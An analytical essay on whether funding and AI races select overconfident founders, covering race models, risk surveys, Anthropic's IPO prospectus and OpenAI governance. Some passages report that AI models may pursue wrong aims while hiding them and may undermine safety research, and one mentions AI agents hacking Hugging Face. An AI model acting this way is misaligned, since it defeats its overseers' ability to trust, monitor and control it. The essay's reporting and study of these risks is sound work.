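A founder can be right about how dangerous AI is and still overestimate her company's ability to manage the danger. Suppose she believes that a new kind of model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes special precautions, and that her company's precautions would prevent nine in ten of these catastrophes. She would put the remaining risk at 2%. If the precautions would prevent only half, the remaining risk is 10%, five times her estimate. A survey limited to how dangerous she thinks AI is would not reveal this error.

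A founder may also overplace her company by thinking it is safer than its rivals when it isn't. Bengio writes that each American company believes it must reach AI that can improve itself before the others do. He also writes that each claims it alone would use such AI morally, which can be true of at most one of them.

A founder can also think AI is dangerous but that her own company adds little to the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but that his work hardly changes the odds, because another company would build it anyway. If ten companies reason this way, each may be right that it would achieve little by quitting on its own, although together they create all of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reasoning explains only part of what AI companies do.

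These errors could lead very different people to start AI companies. One founder may think AI is harmless and want the money, while another may think it is extremely dangerous but believe that only she can build it safely. Selection for overconfidence could therefore produce founders who worry about catastrophe more than most people do but still underestimate the risk their own companies create.

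### A project that harms outsiders

An invented example shows why investors may fund a project that does more harm than good on average. The project costs $5 billion and has a 10% chance of earning $100 billion, so investors expect to gain $5 billion on average. It also has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm to outsiders, or $20 billion on average. When that harm is included, the project loses $15 billion on average.

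A founder who cares as much about the harm as about the profit will go ahead only if she thinks the probability of the harm is below 0.25%.

| Founder's estimate of the chance of harm | Average result she expects, including harm | Her decision | Investors' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Gain of $3 billion | Goes ahead | $5 billion |
| 0.25% | Neither gain nor loss | Could choose either | $5 billion |
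| 1% (correct) | Loss of $15 billion | Declines | $5 billion |
| 5% | Loss of $95 billion | Declines | $5 billion |

The investors' gain is the same in every row. Limited liability caps their loss at the $5 billion they put in, so they have no financial reason to ask which row the founder is in. They can end up funding founders who underrate the harm without preferring them, because the only founders who ask for money either underrate the harm or don't care about it.

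Investors might care about the harm if some of it fell on them. But in this example the project would stay profitable for them until they bore a quarter of the harm. If they owned 1% of everything the catastrophe would destroy, their average loss would be only $200 million. Some investors would also refuse to risk other people's lives, or their own, at any price, but that stops the project only if nobody else will fund it.

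Telling investors about the risk may not change much either. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, the AI company Anthropic acknowledges existential risks in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders. An investor could believe the warning and still buy shares. A catastrophe that killed everyone would make her other investments worthless too, so the risk gives her little reason to invest elsewhere.

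### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project can go ahead even if nobody is selfish and most people judge it correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one of several groups can take an action that affects everyone. Each group wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but each may misjudge it. If a group has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, and the errors of the *N* groups are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

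1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 groups each have a 5% chance of making this mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make it. The decision depends on the most optimistic group, even if the average judgment is right. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the winner overpays because she overestimated the item's value the most.

In one example, an action's true value is −1, and each group's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four groups, at least one would do so about half the time, and with 20, 97% of the time.

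*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this idea to AI, suggesting that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few of those programs could have afforded to train a frontier model, and their errors were probably not independent. If all 20 groups in the first example relied on the same evidence and always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them went ahead would be 5%.

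Frontier AI is expensive, so a founder usually needs an investor to agree, which could provide a second check. Suppose a founder who wrongly wants to go ahead can ask one investor, who wrongly agrees 20% of the time. With 20 groups, the chance that at least one project goes ahead falls from 64% to 18%. But if each founder can ask ten investors, and the investors' errors are also independent, the chance is 60%. If investors ignore harm to outsiders, they provide no check.

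Groups could protect themselves by demanding more evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a group's estimate of an action's value should be before it acts, assuming the action is as likely to be good as bad and that the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone group should act whenever its estimate is above zero. If two groups could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, for one above 1. But to do this, each group must know that others could also act, and roughly how many.

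The groups could also decide together. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a majority vote among everyone able to take the action, but note that it could exclude people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would exclude the people most worried about AI if they had decided not to found one.

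Deferring to the majority also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Unilateral action may also have done good in the past because people were otherwise too deferential. But a good historical record is weak evidence about an action that could kill everyone, because nobody would be alive to look back on a record that included that outcome.

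### How a race affects safety

Competition affects both whether founders build AI and how carefully they build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

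A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* measures the team's enmity toward its rivals. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, because teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

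Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so its gain is *xse*/*µ*. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *x*/*n*. Teams cut their safety until the gain and the cost are equal, at

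*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If this is more than 1, they take every precaution. The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated with the model's formulas.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, but with less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
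| The same as the first, but with five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| The same as the first, but skill matters less (*µ* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

Every team in the model knows the true risk, so the danger comes from competition, not overconfidence. Overconfidence could add to that danger. In the table's first case, where nobody knows any team's capability, both teams take every precaution. If both believed that skimping on safety was only 80% as dangerous as it is, the chance of disaster would rise from 0% to 25%. If only one believed this, the chance would be about 9%. The race would favor the mistaken team, which would win 54% of the time, and its realistic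 rival would cut its own safety a little to keep up.

### Later race models

Some of these conclusions depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of a race between two states, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

*e*^(*mkᵢ*) / (*e*^(*mkᵢ*) + *e*^(*mkⱼ*))

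Here *e* is about 2.718, *k* is a state's capability minus its spending on safety, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99% chance if *m* is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is safer when every state's capability is public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is very decisive. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this usually outweighs the extra danger when states learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too.

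Openness also helps if it lets competitors see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits grow as they develop a technology, but whose development could permanently end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if its rival stopped too. For example, if another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carried a 3% risk of disaster, the firm would want both to stop. A leader who thought the risk was 1% would want to continue even if the rival had stopped.

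Fudenberg and Koh found that firms that see each other's decisions immediately stop by a definite point, provided the risk eventually becomes high enough. Both may continue until disaster strikes if news of those decisions travels slowly, or if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a type that never stops. One founder who badly underrates the danger, or is merely suspected of doing so, could therefore keep more realistic rivals racing.

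In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model's main illustration, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Each company races because it gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan found that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

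Gan also found that companies would slow to the joint pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues reached a very different result, but Gan's concerns sharing the technology itself, not just revealing who is ahead.

Overconfidence could also explain the racing pace in Gan's model. At that pace, each month saved adds 8.3% to the accumulated hazard, a measure of total risk. Without a prize for arriving first, the companies in the model would accept only 0.75%. Gan attributes the difference to the contest, which he made just strong enough to produce the speed he had assumed. But this assumes the companies know the true hazard. By the same arithmetic, companies that put the hazard at 9% of its true level would race just as fast without a contest. We can't tell from their speed alone whether they feel forced to race or think that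 racing is safe.

### Whether founders' estimates affect what they do

If competition is strong enough, a founder's estimate of the risk may have little effect on whether she competes. Suppose a rival will build dangerous AI if she doesn't, and the danger would be the same whoever builds it. She then faces the same risk whether or not she competes, so only the prize matters to her decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines this problem in a race like the one between the United States and China, along with a "Saviour's Trap" that can arise when one side is safer than the other.

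If a founder thinks she is safer than her rivals, a higher estimate of the danger can make her more willing to race. Suppose she believes her precautions would halve the risk. Winning then seems to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point if she thinks her rival's AI has a 2% chance of causing one, and by 10 points if she thinks it has a 20% chance. If she underrates the danger and overrates her own precautions, correcting only the first error could make her race harder.

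Her estimate matters more if her choice affects what others do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in a competitor's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race and partly because the prize may be smaller than it looks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a country may pause out of self-interest if it thinks catastrophe is likely enough and worse than losing. But when two countries are almost level, fear of falling behind may keep each from pausing.

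*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The study concludes that unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, not only from participants' attitudes to risk. Participants knew the size of the risk and bore it themselves, whereas founders have to guess at a risk that falls mostly on others. Founders' beliefs and concern for other people could therefore matter more than the participants' did.

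### Why experience corrects founders less

Founders usually find out if they have misjudged their sales, because they and their investors can check a year of results against monthly targets. A founder who keeps misjudging them will eventually run out of money.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are much harder to check. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, and years without one are weak evidence. If one founder puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%, five years without one should raise an investor's confidence in the lower estimate only from 50% to 56%. Both founders may have become rich by then. Even if the true chance is 1% a year, ten years will pass without a catastrophe 90% of the time, which is long enough for investors to fund the boldest company several times.

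In other fields, people often learn from someone else's fatal mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed when one of his engines exploded in 1930. His apprentice then developed better safety precautions. Bridge builders can learn from thousands of earlier bridges and, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years.

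But frequent accidents don't guarantee that people will learn. From the 1950s, anesthesia killed 1 to 10 of every 10,000 patients, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades. Anesthetists studied safety throughout this period but seem to have grown used to the deaths. The rate later fell by a factor of about 100, after they adopted simple standards for monitoring patients.

Developers could learn from smaller AI accidents before a catastrophe, but their leaders could also draw the wrong lesson. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) mentions an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. A company that has avoided a serious accident may credit its own precautions, while one that has had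 an accident may think it has fixed the problem. Accidents are still better evidence than none, especially if outsiders investigate them and every company sees the results.

### Why selection might be weak or favor cautious founders

Concern about AI may lead people to start AI companies, either to develop safer methods or to keep less careful people from leading the field. Suppose 80% of the people able to start one are unconcerned and 20% are very concerned. If 1% of the unconcerned and 5% of the concerned start one, the concerned will make up 56% of founders. Alexander points out that some AI company leaders warned about the danger long before they had companies.

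Concern about catastrophe could also help founders succeed. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a founder who shares their worries, and business customers may pay more for a model that is less likely to leak data or damage their systems. Investors may see a careful founder as less likely to cause a scandal or provoke a ban. These advantages would be strongest for precautions that customers and investors can see, and they give a company less reason to guard against a catastrophe that no customer expects to be able to blame on it.

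Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015, AI executives could attract attention and tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, because some funders took the threat seriously. They also suspect that many executives who said this did not fully believe it. If so, funders were selecting people who expressed concern, some of whom may not have acted on it. But the same funding would also have helped founders who did believe it.

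Liability could give investors a reason to ask about harm. In the earlier example, a law that made the company liable for all the harm it caused would have little effect by itself. The company would be worth at most $100 billion, so a 1% chance of losing everything would cost investors at most $1 billion on average, leaving them an expected gain of at least $4 billion. If the law also required full insurance at an accurate price, the insurance would cost the company $20 billion, and investors would refuse to fund the project. A founder who underrated the danger could no longer act on her own estimate, because the price would depend on the insurer's. But no insurer could pay for human extinction, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on.

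Regulation can stop a dangerous project before it causes harm, whatever its founder believes, if regulators judge the danger better than she does and act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A rule also has to cover the right decisions. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and in his model it does not slow the race.

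Finally, founders with low estimates may be right. If the true chance of harm in the example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the project would gain $3 billion on average, and the people who declined to start it would be making a mistake. Founders may also know more than outsiders about what their models can do and how well their precautions work. People who think the danger is great are probably more likely to become safety researchers or campaigners, so those groups may overrate it for the same reason that founders may underrate it.

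## What the record of AI founders and their backers shows

Several leaders of the best-funded AI companies say that the risk of catastrophe from AI is substantial, which would be surprising if fundraising strongly favored founders who dismiss that risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the CEO and a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026 he called on developers to slow down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied that Amodei was right and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a bigger danger than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also agreed, in a post that Grech (2026) quotes in *Dario Is Right*.

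The table compares the leaders of eight companies. It separates founders from hired executives, and venture capital from parent-company funding, because a leader who works for a parent company does not have to win over outside investors.

| Leader and company | Position | Statement on catastrophic risk | Main source of capital | Funding or value | Who can remove the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
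| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Co-founder | Agreed with Amodei's call to pace AI development (September 2026) | Technology companies, SoftBank and venture capital | $852 billion (March 2026) | The board, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Co-founder | More capable AI agents that escaped control could do catastrophic damage (September 2026) | Public shareholders; earlier, venture capital and technology companies | Raised $81.3 billion on listing (November 2026) | The board, most of which a trust elects |
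| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Co-founder, now an executive of the parent company | The chance is above zero and probably not negligible (July 2025) | Parent company, Alphabet | No separate value | Alphabet's management |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Founder | Artificial general intelligence is riskier than nuclear weapons (September 2026) | Parent company, SpaceX, which Musk also founded | SpaceX: $1.75 trillion (June 2026) | In practice only Musk, who holds most of SpaceX's votes |
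| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Co-founder | The main problem with advanced AI is how powerful it will be (November 2025) | Venture capital | $32 billion (April 2025) | Not public |
| Mira Murati, Thinking Machines | Co-founder | Signed a statement on extinction risk (May 2023) | Venture capital | $12 billion (July 2025) | Reportedly nobody without her consent |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI unit | Hired executive | Co-wrote a paper that treats losing control of AI as a serious threat (March 2025) | Parent company, Meta | No separate value | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes |
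| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Founder and chairman, with a hired CEO | Called the idea that AI threatens humanity nonsense (October 2024) | Venture capital | $3.5 billion before new investment (March 2026) | Not public |

Only LeCun dismisses the danger outright. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever and Murati all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This counts against the claim that investors fund only people who think AI is safe.

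But the eight cases are not independent. Altman, Musk and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei and Murati worked there. OpenAI's founders set it up partly because they worried about AI, so five of the eight leaders could share that worry because they come from the same small group. Investors may have been backing OpenAI's best-known researchers and executives, whatever they thought about extinction.

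Some of the statements are also old, and people change their minds, as Bengio did after ChatGPT came out. Murati may no longer agree with the one she signed in 2023.

### How the leaders' estimates compare with surveys

Amodei's estimate is not low for his field. The table shows it alongside estimates from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and from several groups of researchers and forecasters.

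| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI destroys humanity | 10% to 25% |
| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| 1,580 conference researchers (2024) | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | Over half said at least 10% |
| 2,778 AI researchers (2023) | The same | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament (2022) | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | Median of 3% |
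| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | Median of 0.38% |

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey, and Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the tournament. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. The superforecasters' estimate is the lowest, but they made it before ChatGPT was released.

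Nobody knows the true risk, so these figures can't show whether Amodei underrates it. The bottom of his range is about 26 times too high if the superforecasters are right, and the top is far too low if Yudkowsky and Soares are. Such estimates could in principle show whether founders put the risk lower than people who could have started a company but chose not to, but none of the surveys covers that second group.

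Founders who give high estimates of AI risk may still have been selected for lower ones. Suppose a third of the people able to start an AI company put the risk at 2%, a third at 15% and a third at 60%. If only the last group refuses to start one, the average estimate among founders will be 8.5%, compared with almost 26% for the whole pool. Half of the founders will still say 15%, which sounds alarming to most people. High estimates among founders therefore show that selection doesn't keep only the unconcerned, but it may still remove the most frightened.

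### Whether the warnings are sincere

Leaders might warn about catastrophe because they believe in it, because danger makes their products sound powerful, or because they want rules that would hold back competitors. Altman and Musk gave such warnings before they had any AI to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Companies therefore probably did not just invent the danger as advertising, although Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such warnings already helped executives raise money.

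Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in posts quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that Anthropic played down the danger in the document it prepared for investors. These accounts suggest that the warnings about AI are not mainly advertising, because if they were, they should be strongest in front of investors.

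Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) describes nearly the opposite charge, made by the campaigner Max Tegmark. He accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about AI that builds its own successors while telling prospective investors that this work is their "competitive advantage". Both accounts can be true if executives fear the technology, expect to profit from it, and stress whichever suits the audience.

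A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its leaders' sincerity than their statements are, if the sacrifices are large. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a founder's warnings are sincere. If 80% of sincere founders and 50% of insincere ones would delay a product by a few weeks, a delay raises that chance only to 62%. If 30% of sincere founders and 2% of insincere ones would give up a year's lead, giving it up raises the chance to 94%. But if the founder keeps her lead, the chance falls only to 42%, because many sincere founders would also refuse to let a rival they distrust get ahead.

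Gibson reports that OpenAI decided in September to delay its Astra model while it strengthened safeguards. This was probably a sacrifice of the smaller kind. Anthropic has accepted larger losses. Nolan reports that it refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company was clearly willing to lose business over a principle, but that principle concerned how the government used its models, and upholding it did not require Anthropic to build more slowly.

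Amodei's plan for slowing down begins with a step that requires relatively little sacrifice from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he commits the company to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, without waiting for anyone else. Limits on the pace of development come in the second step, which requires coordination across the industry. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Someone who sincerely fears what less careful rivals would do might make the same choice, as the race models show, but someone who just wants to win might also make it.

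Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, could provide a clearer test of whether Anthropic's leaders act on their estimates. Amodei writes that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Yet Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making it the core of Anthropic's business plan, on the grounds that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. It would be much easier to believe that the leaders act on their estimates if Anthropic stopped part of this work because evaluators raised concerns, and lost ground to a competitor as a result.

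Altman and Musk risked very little by supporting Amodei. Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access, a promise outsiders can check. Musk wrote three words. President Trump then called the premise of the plan a "sick conspiracy", and Grech found that neither man had defended the plan by September 17, though that was only three days later. In 2023, Musk both signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and founded xAI.

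### Whether the warnings are aimed at regulators

The investor David Sacks, an influential supporter of faster AI development, has long accused Anthropic of using fears about safety for political advantage. One way to check this is to look at whom Anthropic's proposed rules would burden. They would require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency that could act on them. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

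Thresholds based on revenue and spending would limit the rules to very large developers, including Anthropic, and exempt most small newcomers. The rules would therefore be a poor tool for keeping startups out, but they could still favor Anthropic over a slightly smaller rival that found compliance harder to afford.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown can help a leader keep its lead, but it also gives a company that is falling behind time to catch up, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. A company's position in the race therefore doesn't show why it wants a slowdown.

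Even proof of sincerity would leave the question of overconfidence open, because a founder who fears AI may still overrate her own precautions.

### What investors learned and what they asked

American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the risks to its business in a prospectus, and Anthropic's description was unusually detailed. It ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

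In the most quoted passage, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not use appropriate safeguards. The passage is more guarded than the headlines suggested and gives no probability.

Other disclosures concern more directly whether the company can control the danger. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warnings that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a model pursuing the wrong aims could undermine that work. Models have also become better at hiding their aims, which could make their safety harder for Anthropic to measure. The company added that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Compulsory insurance could therefore stop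 a dangerous project because nobody would sell the policy.

Investors still put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, buying 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes this as a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

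Reports disagree about what Anthropic was worth. The opening price of $111.50 briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. With the same share count, the closing price implies at least $1.7 trillion. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, puts the value at over $1.3 trillion, perhaps because of a different share count.

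A high price does not mean that investors thought a catastrophe unlikely, since one would ruin their other investments too. Their questions may be better evidence of what they consider their concern. In meetings, investors asked Anthropic's chief financial officer about competition, pressure on profits from freely available models, and delays in building data centers, according to 0dev's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*. This account is brief and secondhand, and investors may also have asked about safety.

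The research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic before the prospectus appeared. It estimated that the company would have to spend $3 billion to $5 billion if it suddenly lost the computing power it rents from SpaceX, which can end the contract with 90 days' notice. PitchBook also rated Anthropic's governance at 8.0, but expected to revise the score to between 5.5 and 8.5 once it knew, among other things, whether the founders would keep control. An analyst can put a price on both risks, but the harm that AI might do to people outside the company has no obvious place in such a valuation.

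Some earlier investors did care about that harm. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found organizations that study extinction risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A founder's worry about AI probably appealed to such a backer. But that round raised $124 million, and Anthropic's stock market listing raised more than 650 times as much. Concerned investors may be able to choose which founders get started, but they cannot provide most of the money a frontier developer later needs.

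Nobody has a list of the founders whom investors turned down, so we can learn little about investors' preferences from the companies they funded. If investors back ten AI companies and six have worried founders, for example, they could prefer worried founders, or most of the founders seeking money could have been worried.

| Founders who asked for money | Worried founders funded | Unworried founders funded | Whom investors favored |
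|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worried, 80 unworried | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | The worried, by six to one |
| 90 worried, 10 unworried | 6 of 90 (7%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | The unworried, by six to one |

The funded companies look the same in both rows. People who were too frightened to start a company would not appear in either.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

Investors could limit the damage from choosing a bad leader if someone could later remove that person. OpenAI's board tried this in November 2023. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business and had no duty to make money for investors. On November 17, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and made Murati interim CEO.

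Investors immediately pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Altman was back as CEO within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

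The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together without him, because nearly all of its employees threatened to leave. The employees had money at stake, since they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many may have acted out of loyalty, or out of anger that the board had explained so little.

None of this proves that Altman was overconfident. The directors complained about his honesty. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed them to a breakdown in trust, not to the board's concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

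The episode therefore can't test the prediction that boards dismiss very overconfident CEOs. It does show that such a dismissal could fail if staff and investors side with the leader, which they are most likely to do while his bets are succeeding.

Anthropic's founders have gone further in protecting their control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's arrangements divide power among several groups:

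- A trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- The seven co-founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Employees other than the co-founders receive shares that let them vote on certain limited matters.
- Ordinary public shareholders get one vote per share, so they can never outvote the founders.

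Mowshowitz reads the full filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave has formal power at Anthropic. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for ordinary good governance than for AI safety.

This structure removes investors' usual checks on a founder, but it also removes their power to replace a careful founder with a faster one. Whether it makes a catastrophe less likely depends on the founders' judgment. Investors have little financial leverage either. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, although it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

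Leaders who work for a parent company are easier to remove. Zuckerberg could replace Wang without fearing an investor revolt, and Alphabet could replace Hassabis. But whoever controls the parent would choose the successor, and might prefer someone bolder.

### When worried employees leave

Selection can continue after a company has raised money, if the people most worried about catastrophe leave first. On September 8, 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts accusing it and OpenAI of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models at the two companies but joined Anthropic only in July, according to paddo. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he denied his warning was a marketing stunt.

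Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track, though he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

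Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand what is at stake but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. If he is right, the error to look for is overplacement.

David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI is closer to a charge of overestimation. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches and resigned after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

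A method that worked well on weak systems could make a company overconfident about fixing problems on strong ones. But Robinson's account is one side of a dispute, and it describes a company's habits without measuring any leader's beliefs.

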